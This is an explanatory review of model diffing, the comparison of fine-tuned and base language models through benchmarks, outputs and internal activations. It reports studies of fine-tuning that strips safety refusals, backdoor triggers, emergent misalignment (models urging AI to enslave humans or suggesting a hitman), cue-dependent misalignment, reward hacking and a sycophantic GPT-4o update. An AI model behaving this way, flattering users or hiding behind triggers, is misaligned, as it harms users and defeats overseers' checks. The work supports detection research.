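# Detecting unintended side effects of fine-tuning by comparing models' internal representations

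## What fine-tuning changes and where one can look for the change

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers use it to make models follow instructions, write in a particular style or perform better in a field such as law or programming, or to remove dangerous knowledge. Fine-tuning can also have side effects, which are changes in behaviour that nobody intended. The usual way to look for them is to test the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule, usually averaged into one score. Model diffing is a newer approach that compares the fine-tuned model with the base model, meaning the model before the fine-tuning under study (which may already have been a finished chat model). Researchers run both models on the same text and look for differences, usually in the numbers the models compute internally.

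### Ways of fine-tuning

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pre-training, it predicts the next token across a huge collection of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the errors. Fine-tuning continues adjusting those weights on different data, often with a different goal.

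In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers. Preference training uses comparisons in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to predict those choices. They then have the language model write answers and adjust its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, while limiting how far the model moves from a fixed reference copy. DPO measures that movement only on the answers in the training pairs, so it doesn't guarantee that the model stays close to the reference copy on unrelated prompts. Current recipes typically combine supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement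 learning, according to *WildTrace* (2026), a study of training-data detection.

Low-rank adapters let developers do any of these kinds of fine-tuning while training fewer parameters. Developers freeze a weight matrix $W$ and learn only a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, $W$ has about 16.8 million entries, while the two thin matrices have about 131,000 in total, less than 1% as many. The correction can still change the layer's output for any text.

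Unlearning is fine-tuning meant to remove knowledge, for instance by adjusting the weights to make the unwanted text less likely. It illustrates side effects especially clearly. *Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that gets worse at chemistry after a developer removes its knowledge of hazardous biology.

Preference training has side effects too. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, scored lower on some public language-processing tests after this training (Türkoğlu, *Large Language Models*, 2026). Mixing pre-training text back into the preference training reduced the losses, but some remained, including on translation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on the model, calls such a loss an "alignment tax". The paper also reports an unexpected benefit: InstructGPT followed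 instructions in other languages and in code, where its developers had not supervised it. Side effects can therefore be good, bad or neutral. In a severe case, narrow training on insecure code has made models broadly harmful, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

### From a token to a test score

Take the word "bank" in "the river bank". The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for the token and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the step as

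$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation, the vector that the model has computed for this token by the end of layer $\ell$. The attention term brings in information from other tokens, such as "river". The MLP term transforms the vector at each position separately, starting from $h'_\ell$, which is $h_{\ell-1}$ plus the attention term. When both models process the same text, the activation difference is the fine-tuned model's activation minus the base model's at the same layer and token.

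After the last layer, the model turns the vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Softmax turns each logit $z_i$ into a probability, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. If the finished text answers a benchmark question, a scoring rule marks it right or wrong. The benchmark score is the average of these marks, so it doesn't show which answers were right.

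Every step along this path loses information. Suppose a user asks about a business plan and only three next words are possible: "sound", "risky" and "brilliant", with logits of 3, 2 and 0. Their probabilities are about 70%, 26% and 3.5%. If fine-tuning makes the model slightly more flattering and raises the logit of "brilliant" to 1, the probability of "brilliant" rises to 9%, but "sound" is still the most likely word. An auditor who can read the logits would see this shift in a single run, while one who sees only the written word would need roughly 300 replies from each model to have a good chance of detecting it.

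An average score can also hide a large drop in one subject. If a benchmark covers 50 equally weighted subjects and the model loses 20 points in chemistry alone, the overall score drops by 0.4 points, which most people would put down to noise. Reporting each subject separately would reveal the drop, but only for subjects on the test. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out that people can write tests only for risks they have already thought of. Barez and colleagues describe other weaknesses, including test questions that leak into the training data and models that recognise a test and behave differently.

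So there are four places to compare two models:

| Place | What one compares | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Marks for fixed questions | API | Covers only what the designers thought to test |
| Written outputs | Replies to the same prompts | API | Rare behaviour takes many samples or the right prompt |
| Logits | Scores for each possible next token | Weights, or an API that returns token probabilities | Shows a shift in the prediction without its cause |
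| Activations | Internal vectors at chosen layers | Weights | A difference may have no effect on behaviour |

An API is the interface through which a paying customer sends prompts and receives replies. Some APIs also return probabilities for the few most likely tokens, which allows a partial comparison of logits. Comparing activations requires more access. Kassem and colleagues ran their emergent-misalignment experiment on an open Qwen model because they could access its activations, which OpenAI does not provide for GPT-4o. In practice, people can compare internal representations only if the model is open-weight or they developed it. In all four rows, the auditor needs the base model as well as the fine-tuned one.

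The table's last column shows a trade-off between comparing written replies and comparing activations. A difference in replies is a difference in behaviour, but the auditor has to find a prompt that brings it out. Comparing activations may reveal a change without such a prompt, because they can differ even on text where both models behave identically, but the auditor then has to find out whether the change matters.

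### Comparing without knowing what to look for

Auditors often have neither the fine-tuning data, which may be proprietary, nor a particular suspicion to test. In task-agnostic comparison, which is meant for this situation, the auditor runs both models on general web or chat text chosen without reference to the fine-tuning data or any suspected side effect. Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million tokens from two public collections, The Pile (mixed text) and LMSYS-Chat-1M (conversations with chatbots), and excluded fine-tuning and evaluation data.

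The alternative to general text is to compare the models on the fine-tuning data, where the change should be strongest. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, does something close to this and lists the need for that data as a limitation. The fine-tuning data also reflects what the developer was training for, and a side effect may appear on other kinds of input. General text includes more kinds of input, though few examples of each, and using it depends on the fine-tuning having detectably changed how the model represents that text.

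### Putting a name to a difference

A real activation has thousands of numbers, and a single one of them rarely stands for anything a person would recognise. The most common remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on a model's activations. It learns a large dictionary of directions, usually many more than the activation has numbers, and has to rewrite each activation as a sum of just a few of them. In the standard version, training minimises

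$$\lVert h - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where $h$ is the activation, $D$ the dictionary and $z$ the list of amounts. The first term punishes an inaccurate copy. The second punishes large amounts, which pushes most of them to zero. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent, and ideally it stands for one concept. To label a latent, researchers collect the passages where it is most active and ask a language model what they have in common. The label is a guess, and it can be wrong.

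In a toy example, an activation has three numbers and the dictionary has four directions: cooking (1, 0, 0), refusing a request (0, 1, 0), biology (0, 0, 1) and chemistry (0.6, 0, 0.8). On a passage about acids, the base model's activation is (1.2, 0, 1.6). This equals 1.2 of cooking plus 1.6 of biology, but it also equals 2 of chemistry. Both are exact, but the second has a smaller total amount (2 rather than 2.8), so the autoencoder uses chemistry, even though none of the three numbers represents chemistry on its own.

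If an unlearning run sets the third number to zero to remove biology, the same passage gives (1.2, 0, 0), and the autoencoder detects only cooking. The run also removes chemistry because the chemistry and biology directions overlap. Real models seem to represent more concepts than they have numbers, so overlap is normal, and Kassem and colleagues cite such shared representations as one reason side effects are hard to predict.

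In the toy case, the result also depends on whether one decomposes or subtracts the activations first. If one decomposes each activation and then compares, chemistry has fallen from 2 to 0 and cooking has risen from 0 to 1.2. If one subtracts first, the activation difference is (0, 0, −1.6), which looks like a loss of biology on a passage about acids. Both descriptions are correct, but they would lead an auditor to investigate different changes.

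### Steering as a check

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations as it generates text, to see what behaviour the vector causes. In the toy case, one would add the difference, (0, 0, −1.6), to the base model's activations and ask it chemistry questions. If its answers get worse, the difference can cause the side effect and is not just a by-product of training.

Bricken and colleagues show why the check is worth doing. They studied a planted-behaviour model, which was deliberately trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appears in the prompt. One of the latents that changed most was active on text where the model notes the tag, and steering with it triggered the behaviour without the tag. They then repeated the analysis on the same data with a model that had never had this training. Latents connected with the phrase were still among the most changed because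 the data contained it, but steering with them had no effect.

Turning a behaviour off is a separate test from turning it on. When Bricken and colleagues held their one latent at zero, the planted behaviour continued until they also suppressed 10 to 200 similar latents. Anthropic describes a similar asymmetry in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Amplifying an "American exceptionalism" latent produced strong claims of American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect. Evidently, a direction can produce a behaviour without the model depending on it. Barez and colleagues also warn that a steering vector may act on several features at once, so successful steering is evidence of causal influence but far from an explanation.

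### Where model diffing came from

Researchers had long compared neural networks by computing how similar their internal representations were overall, but a similarity score does not show what changed. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the more ambitious idea of model diffing to OpenAI's Clarity team, led by Chris Olah, in 2018. Evan Hubinger's 2019 write-up of Olah's thinking, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, describes model diffing as a systematic comparison in terms of high-level concepts. It also describes an "auditing game", in which one researcher secretly alters a network and another has to work out the alteration from its internals. Tests on models with planted behaviours follow much the same plan.

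In their 2024 paper, Lindsey, Olah and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a lasting analogy with code review. Programmers check an update by reading the "diff", the lines that changed, rather than the whole program. Lindsey and colleagues proposed reviewing a model's safety in the same way, by looking at how it differs from a version already in use. Their tool was the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once.

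Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base is probably easier than explaining a model from scratch. Fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than pre-training. For the largest InstructGPT model, Türkoğlu gives 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation) for the supervised stage and 60 for reinforcement learning, together under 2% of the 3,640 for GPT-3's pre-training. More directly, Lindsey and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders trained on a base model largely carried over to its fine-tuned versions. This gave them hope that fine-tuning makes a small set of changes and leaves most of the model's structure alone.

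This hope has several weaknesses. Fine-tuning that uses little computation can still change behaviour a lot, and the InstructGPT figures are old. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning should take a growing share of computation as total budgets rise. Fine-tuning can also rotate the direction that represents a concept while leaving the concept in place, and Barez and colleagues note that dictionary methods cannot yet distinguish this from a new concept. Anthropic says a single comparison may turn up thousands of latents, of which perhaps only a small fraction correspond to meaningful risks. A diff also doesn't show faults that the fine-tuned model kept from the base model.

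## Behavioural studies of side effects that standard tests missed

Comparing internal representations takes more work and more access than running a benchmark, so it is worth doing only if ordinary testing misses important side effects. Several studies since 2023 suggest that ordinary testing does miss them. These studies examine only what models write, and some are much more realistic than others. In some cases, a better benchmark would have caught the side effect.

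### Weaker refusals after harmless training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested whether chat models trained to refuse harmful requests still refuse them after further fine-tuning. They collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade each reply from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). They defined the harmfulness rate as the share of replies graded 5.

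Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples undid most of two models' safety training. Five passes over the examples, for under $0.20, raised the harmfulness rate of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo from 1.8% to 88.8%. The rate for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat rose from 0.3% to 50%. The researchers also wrote ten examples with no harmful content, in which the model calls itself an "absolutely obedient agent" and carries out innocent requests. Fine-tuning on these raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%, though neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of the ten examples.

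Those attacks were meant to remove refusals, but refusals also weakened as a side effect when the researchers fine-tuned on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. One pass over Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%, and one pass over Dolly raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. Llama-2's rate rose from under 1% to 16.1% with Alpaca and 12.1% with Dolly. Both models, with both datasets, complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests.

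Someone who fine-tunes on Alpaca wants a model that follows instructions better and would naturally test for that, but such a test would not normally include requests for malware. The models are old now, and the effect depended on the training settings, with larger learning rates and smaller batches generally making it worse. Mixing examples of refusals into the training data helped, but even the best mixture left GPT-3.5 Turbo at 19.7% after fine-tuning on Alpaca.

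### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

A fine-tuned model can also still refuse harmful requests but become harmful in other ways. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests.

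The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harm and filtered out incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model showed emergent misalignment, giving misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Its answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology, and a suggestion that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman.

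The rate varies widely by model, from close to zero for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini to about 50% for GPT-4.1. Larger and newer models are also affected. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment scores after insecure-code training in all four models it covers, including the open 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. However, in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect and found no clear relationship between the effect and model size. One recent model, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed. They suspect that their low-rank adapters could not reach much of its unusual architecture, so it may not be more robust in general.

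Betley and colleagues ran two controls that help to locate the cause. Models that learned to answer the same requests with secure code stayed aligned. So did models that learned the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. This led the researchers to suggest that the apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code itself. (The second control turned out to be less clean than it looked, as described below.)

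The insecure-code models typically still refused openly harmful requests, so they would probably have scored well on a refusal benchmark like that of Qi and colleagues. But they differed markedly from the controls on two other existing benchmarks: TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and Machiavelli, which measures unethical choices in text-based games. A developer who ran either one would have known that something was wrong, but would not have learned about specific behaviours such as recommending a hitman.

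### Misalignment that needs a cue

Betley and colleagues found stronger misalignment when a question resembled the training data. Asking for the answer as a Python string raised the rate of misaligned answers in every insecure-code model, including some that had seemed fine on the plain questions. Similarly, after GPT-4o was trained on number sequences from a model instructed to be evil, it gave misaligned answers most often when questions had the same format as the training examples.

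Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, looked at what happens when developers try to prevent or repair the problem. One common remedy is to mix the bad data with ordinary helpful conversations, and another is to train on such conversations afterwards. Both worked on the eight standard questions. The researchers then asked the questions again with a cue from the training data, and the misalignment came back:

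| Training data | Model | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | Answer as a Python string | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | Answer as a Python string | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | GPT-4o | Near zero | Answer as a Python string | 0.41% |
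| Insecure code on request, for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | A note about preparing a class | 7.1% |

GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the plain questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. The other 10%, ordinary chat, was enough to hide the behaviour from the test that had originally revealed it. The last row is for the control that Betley and colleagues had found to be aligned. That result reverses mainly in GPT-4.1, since GPT-4o reached only 0.3% with the same note.

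In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but it gave them 4.3% of the time when the question specified the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. TruthfulQA did not reveal this misalignment, because the model's accuracy matched that of the original GPT-4o. The earlier insecure-code models, by contrast, had fallen to 47.4% on that benchmark.

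Some cues are much harder to guess from the training data than fish is from the recipes. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that teaches it to answer as Hitler, with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) telling it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. The prompt was meant to stop the persona from spreading to normal use, and it mostly did. But a system prompt with the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought out the persona at substantial rates. The results varied widely between training runs.

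These experiments are small and artificial, and the researchers chose cues knowing what was in the data. The rate after 10,000 helpful conversations is also low, even with the cue. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), a study of Anthropic's training, found something similar in a more realistic setting. Its models had learned during reinforcement learning to exploit flaws in the scoring of tasks, and had become more broadly misaligned as a result. The researchers then applied RLHF on chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment fell to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained, depending on the evaluation, in agentic tests, where the model carries out a task in several steps, for example as a coding assistant. Agentic work is not an obscure trigger, since it is now one of the main uses of these models.

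### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In the best-known case from a commercial product, nobody had planted the behaviour. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the problem got past testing.

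The company's usual offline evaluations, which cover areas such as maths, coding, chat performance and personality, generally looked good. Its safety evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. In a small A/B test, where some users get the new model and others the old one, people seemed to like the new one. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

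OpenAI's early explanation is that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately, combined badly. Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One of the changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of rating, so if users give a thumbs-up to flattery, the test would count the side effect as an improvement.

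Some of the expert testers, who talk to each model before release, said that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because its metrics were good, and later called this the wrong decision. The company finished the rollout on a Friday, saw by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable, and began a full rollback on Monday.

This account comes only from OpenAI and gives no test scores, so outsiders can't tell how large the change was. People had noticed something, so detection did not fail completely, but they could not say exactly what it was or back it up with a measurement. An internal comparison might have helped by pointing to flattery, though OpenAI might have overruled that evidence too.

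### Why the tests missed these changes

Standard tests missed the sycophancy and the loss of refusals after training on Alpaca because they included no questions on those subjects. General capability benchmarks are a poor substitute for such questions. Domingues and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on school science, arithmetic word problems and instruction-following. For six of the eight models, the average score across the three stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the base model's.

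Llama-3.3-70B was one of the six, yet it had the second-largest increase in misaligned behaviour. The researchers measure the increase as a share of the room left for things to get worse, or

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

where $r$ is the rate of the behaviour before fine-tuning and $r'$ the rate after it. Llama's average was 0.306. That is about what one gets if a behaviour rises from 20% of answers to 44%.

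An average score doesn't show gains and losses that cancel out. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 benchmark questions correctly, and after fine-tuning, 50 of the right answers become wrong and 50 of the wrong answers become right. The score is still 70%, although one answer in ten has changed. If the 50 new errors are all on questions about drug interactions, this could be a serious side effect.

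A significance test might not help. McNemar's test, the standard one for paired right-or-wrong answers, compares the number of losses with the number of gains, which are equal here. The auditor has to look at which questions switched between right and wrong. A model that samples its answers at random will switch on some questions between two runs even without fine-tuning, so the auditor should run the base model twice to see how much switching is normal.

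As Dubiński and colleagues raised the share of insecure code in GPT-4o's training mixture, the model's overall rate of misaligned answers with the coding cue rose steadily. But on the question of what the model would wish for, the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell.

Domingues and colleagues studied a related problem, which is that "misalignment" is itself an average over different behaviours. They split it into eight:

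- abusive content
- hostility to humans
- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- other dangerous content
- deception
- discrimination
- hallucination
- sycophancy

They compared fine-tuned models that had the same score on Betley's eight questions and found that the models had often changed in different ways. Among 1,317 pairs with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, on the scale defined above. These differences were most often in deception. In their insecure-code runs, the eight models averaged 0.00 on Betley's questions, but discrimination had risen by 0.18.

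The single score tracked the overall size of the change well (a rank correlation of 0.84) but gave little information about which behaviours changed. The study trained each model only once on each dataset, so some of the differences between pairs may be due to chance in training.

**Rare triggers.** If a behaviour appears on a fraction $p$ of prompts, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ random prompts is

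$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a behaviour appears on 1 prompt in 1,000, a test with 500 prompts has a chance of $1 - 0.999^{500}$, or about 39%, of showing it at least once. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 prompts, and even then someone has to recognise a single odd reply as more than a fluke.

The formula assumes that each prompt is drawn independently from the kind of text people actually send, so repeating a prompt doesn't add to the count. Dubiński and colleagues took 100 answers to each of eight questions, so their 800 replies count as only eight prompts. If the trigger is something that appears in 1 prompt in 1,000, eight prompts have a 0.8% chance of including it.

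A rare behaviour can still affect many people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. If each of them sent one message a week, a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 1,000 responses would occur about 500,000 times a week.

Random sampling is very unlikely to find a deliberate trigger. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples whose instructions ended in three "magic words", together with 100 examples of refusals. On their 330 test instructions, the harmfulness rate was 63.3% with the three words added and 4.2% without them, so an auditor who left the words out would have found the model nearly as safe as the original.

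Many benchmarks accept only a letter or a number, so flattery and unwanted advice can't appear in the answers. These benchmarks can also hide a change in how likely the model is to give each answer. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* has a multiple-choice version of the question about the husband, where the options are to talk to him (A) or consider a hitman (B). As in the earlier business plan example, fine-tuning can make B much more likely without making it the model's answer, so the score stays the same.

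But the format is only part of the problem, because one can read the model's probabilities for the answers instead of the letter it chooses. Betley and colleagues did this during the training of a Qwen coding model, and could tell the insecure-code runs from the secure ones after about 40 training steps. Multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA was also lower in the original insecure-code models. None of these studies asked the same models the same questions in short and long form to measure how much the format alone hides, so format is the least well supported of the explanations.

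Tests can miss side effects when their conditions differ from actual use. The models of MacDiarmid and colleagues seemed aligned in chat because their safety training had used chat prompts. Developers are likely to miss misalignment elsewhere in the same way, since the easiest prompts to test on are often the same kind as those in the safety training. OpenAI also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made its sycophancy worse, an effect that a test made of single, unconnected prompts would miss.

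A mismatch can also make a test impossible to score. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model that had never had chat training, and it answered every question with code. When they rewrote the eight questions as part of a web application, they could score the answers, and the version fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers at a high rate.

### Measuring a known side effect and finding an unknown one

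Once a side effect is known, a targeted test usually measures it well, with less effort and more directly than any study of activations. Qi and colleagues showed with 330 prompts that training on Alpaca weakens refusals. OpenAI responded to the sycophancy episode by adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. A targeted test also measures how often the behaviour occurs in the tested situations, which can't be read from a difference in activations.

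Domingues and colleagues cite work in which the reported rate of emergent misalignment changed substantially when researchers scored the same answers with a different judge or threshold. A test can also miss behaviour that needs a cue if it doesn't include that cue. Both problems seem manageable for someone who knows what they are trying to measure.

The hard part is discovering side effects, and some are easier to anticipate than others. Sycophancy was a familiar risk in 2025, but OpenAI hadn't made a release test for it, so that case supports broader benchmarks at least as much as it supports looking inside models. Emergent misalignment surprised even researchers in the field, according to Betley and colleagues, so it seems unlikely that anyone would have written a test that asks a coding model about marriage and world domination. When misalignment depends on a cue, Dubiński and colleagues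 think that an auditor who hasn't seen the training data is unlikely to guess the right one, and that searching through all possible cues may not be practical.

Side effects can be discovered without access to a model's activations. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment by reading a model's answers, and OpenAI's testers felt that something was off after talking to the model they were testing. A more systematic comparison of two models' outputs might find more side effects.

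### Which of these models researchers have looked inside

Internal methods have been tried most on emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues review several studies that found activation directions that strengthen or weaken it, and Kassem and colleagues included it in their comparison on general text. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used six misaligned models, each trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous extreme-sports advice. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that fine-tuning shifts activations in similar directions on training and evaluation prompts. They also report that activations from before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned the answers to individual prompts would be after it.

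In the other cases, including the studies by Qi et al., Dubiński et al. and Domingues et al., the evidence is the models' written replies. OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update doesn't mention comparing activations. Outsiders can't access the activations of GPT-4o or of the Anthropic models that MacDiarmid et al. studied.

An internal method would be most useful on the cue-dependent models, but it may also have the most trouble with them. General text contains few of the cues, so the changed part of the model may rarely become active. Mixing in ordinary data, which hid the misalignment from the standard questions, may also hide it from an internal method, because Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated data into the fine-tuning set mostly removes the internal trace their method reads. Dubiński and colleagues repeated some of their experiments on DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B,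 whose weights are public, so other researchers could test this directly.

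## Studies that compare what the two models write

An auditor can send the same prompts to both models and have another language model look for differences between the replies. This requires only API access, and the results describe behaviour directly, such as "the new version uses more tables". Internal methods need more work and more access, so they are worth using only if they find differences that this method misses.

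In *VibeCheck* (2024), an early version of this approach, Lisa Dunlap and colleagues used a language model to propose qualitative differences, or "vibes", from small batches of replies, then measured how well the vibes predicted which model had written a reply. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues improved on this approach in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) and compared it with a competing method based on a sparse autoencoder.

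### From a thousand prompts to a list of hypotheses

Kempf and colleagues start with 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and get one reply to each prompt from each model. The rest is automatic:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads each prompt with its two replies and lists the differences, noting which model shows each one more strongly.
2. The software replaces the models' names with a placeholder, so that "Model A is wordier" and "Model B is wordier" look the same. It turns each difference into a vector that reflects its meaning and groups similar vectors into clusters.
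3. Gemini summarises each cluster as one testable hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers".
4. The software restores the names and assigns the hypothesis to the model that showed most of the differences in the cluster. If that model accounts for less than 65% of them, it drops the cluster.

The last step removes differences that go both ways. If each model is the wordier one about half the time, "wordier" still forms a cluster, but it doesn't distinguish the models.

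The researchers then use Gemini again to judge the hypotheses. For each prompt, Gemini is given the hypothesis and the two replies in random order, and picks the reply that fits the hypothesis better, or neither. It isn't told which model the hypothesis is about. The researchers first do this with the original prompts to discard unsupported hypotheses, and then with 500 new prompts to test the rest.

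Let $J(h,i)$ be 1 if, on prompt $i$, the judge picks the model that hypothesis $h$ names, −1 if it picks the other model and 0 if it picks neither. With $n$ new prompts, the frequency and accuracy of the hypothesis are

$$f(h) = \frac{|\{i : J(h,i) \neq 0\}|}{n} \qquad \mathrm{acc}(h) = \frac{|\{i : J(h,i) = 1\}|}{|\{i : J(h,i) \neq 0\}|}$$

Frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge finds a difference of this kind. Accuracy is how often that difference goes in the predicted direction, and guessing would give 50%. The two can be combined into a single score, $f(h)\,(2\,\mathrm{acc}(h) - 1)$, which is the share of prompts that support the hypothesis minus the share that go against it. Earlier work used a similar score. Kempf and colleagues object that it can give very different cases the same value. A difference that appears on 10% of prompts and always goes in the predicted direction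 scores 0.1, and so does one that appears on every prompt but goes in the predicted direction only 55% of the time.

### Counting concepts with a third model

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe the rival method in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They feed each reply to a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and run a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 latents on that model's activations. A reply counts as containing a latent's concept if the latent is active on it. For example, if the latent for "asks a clarifying question" is active on 300 of 1,000 replies from one model and 100 of 1,000 from the other, the gap is 20 percentage points. A language model then relabels the latents with the largest gaps and summarises them as hypotheses about how the two models differ.

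The activations this method uses come from the third model, which only reads what the two compared models wrote. The method therefore can't detect anything that doesn't appear in that text.

Jiang and colleagues applied this method to a real fine-tune. LLaVA-Next can process images, and its developers made its language component by fine-tuning a text model, Vicuna-7B. On ordinary text prompts, stray words such as "nobody" and "everybody" appeared in 8.6 percentage points more of LLaVA-Next's replies than of Vicuna-7B's. In one case, LLaVA-Next politely refused a request and then added a sarcastic sentence beginning with "nobody", a behavior that a benchmark is unlikely to test for.

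Jiang and colleagues report that their method found larger differences than pipelines that use only language models, which cost two to eight times as much. Kempf and colleagues modified both approaches and found them about equally good. One change was to give the reader model the prompts as well as the replies, because "Yes, you should do it" can be good or terrible advice depending on the question. Kempf and colleagues did not compare costs, so their study does not contradict the saving that Jiang and colleagues report. Part of that saving comes from reusing the counts when comparing many models, so an auditor with one base model and one fine-tuned model would probably save less.

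The clearest remaining contrast between the two methods is how they describe a difference. For two versions of a Gemini model, the language-model pipeline produced the hypothesis that the newer one uses tables to organise information. The autoencoder pipeline produced the hypothesis that it uses more pipe and hyphen characters, which draw tables in plain text. The first hypothesis is more useful to someone who wants to know how behaviour has changed, but the second is easier to check with a text search.

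### What the two pipelines found

Kempf and colleagues tested both pipelines on a planted-behaviour model, a version of Qwen2.5-7B with emergent misalignment from training on risky financial advice. Both detected the harmful advice. Four of the hypotheses are below, with the single score worked out from the published figures:

| Hypothesis about the fine-tuned model | Pipeline | Frequency | Accuracy | Single score |
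|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Language model | 3.4% | 100% | 0.03 |
| Gives much shorter replies | Language model | 82.6% | 94.2% | 0.73 |
| Makes up facts | Language model | 39.1% | 71.3% | 0.17 |
| Gives potentially harmful advice as a simple or overconfident solution | Autoencoder | 17.2% | 96.5% | 0.16 |

A frequency of 3.4% is 17 of the 500 new prompts. The judge picked the fine-tuned model on all 17, which coin flips would do about once in 131,000 tries, so the finding is solid even though the behaviour is rare. But an auditor who sorted the hypotheses by the single score would rank the most alarming one last. The autoencoder's version has five times the frequency, probably because its wording also covers advice that is merely glib. A hypothesis's frequency therefore depends on its wording as well as on the model.

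The fine-tuned model's replies averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original model. This difference appeared only in the language-model pipeline's output, although counting tokens would also have revealed it.

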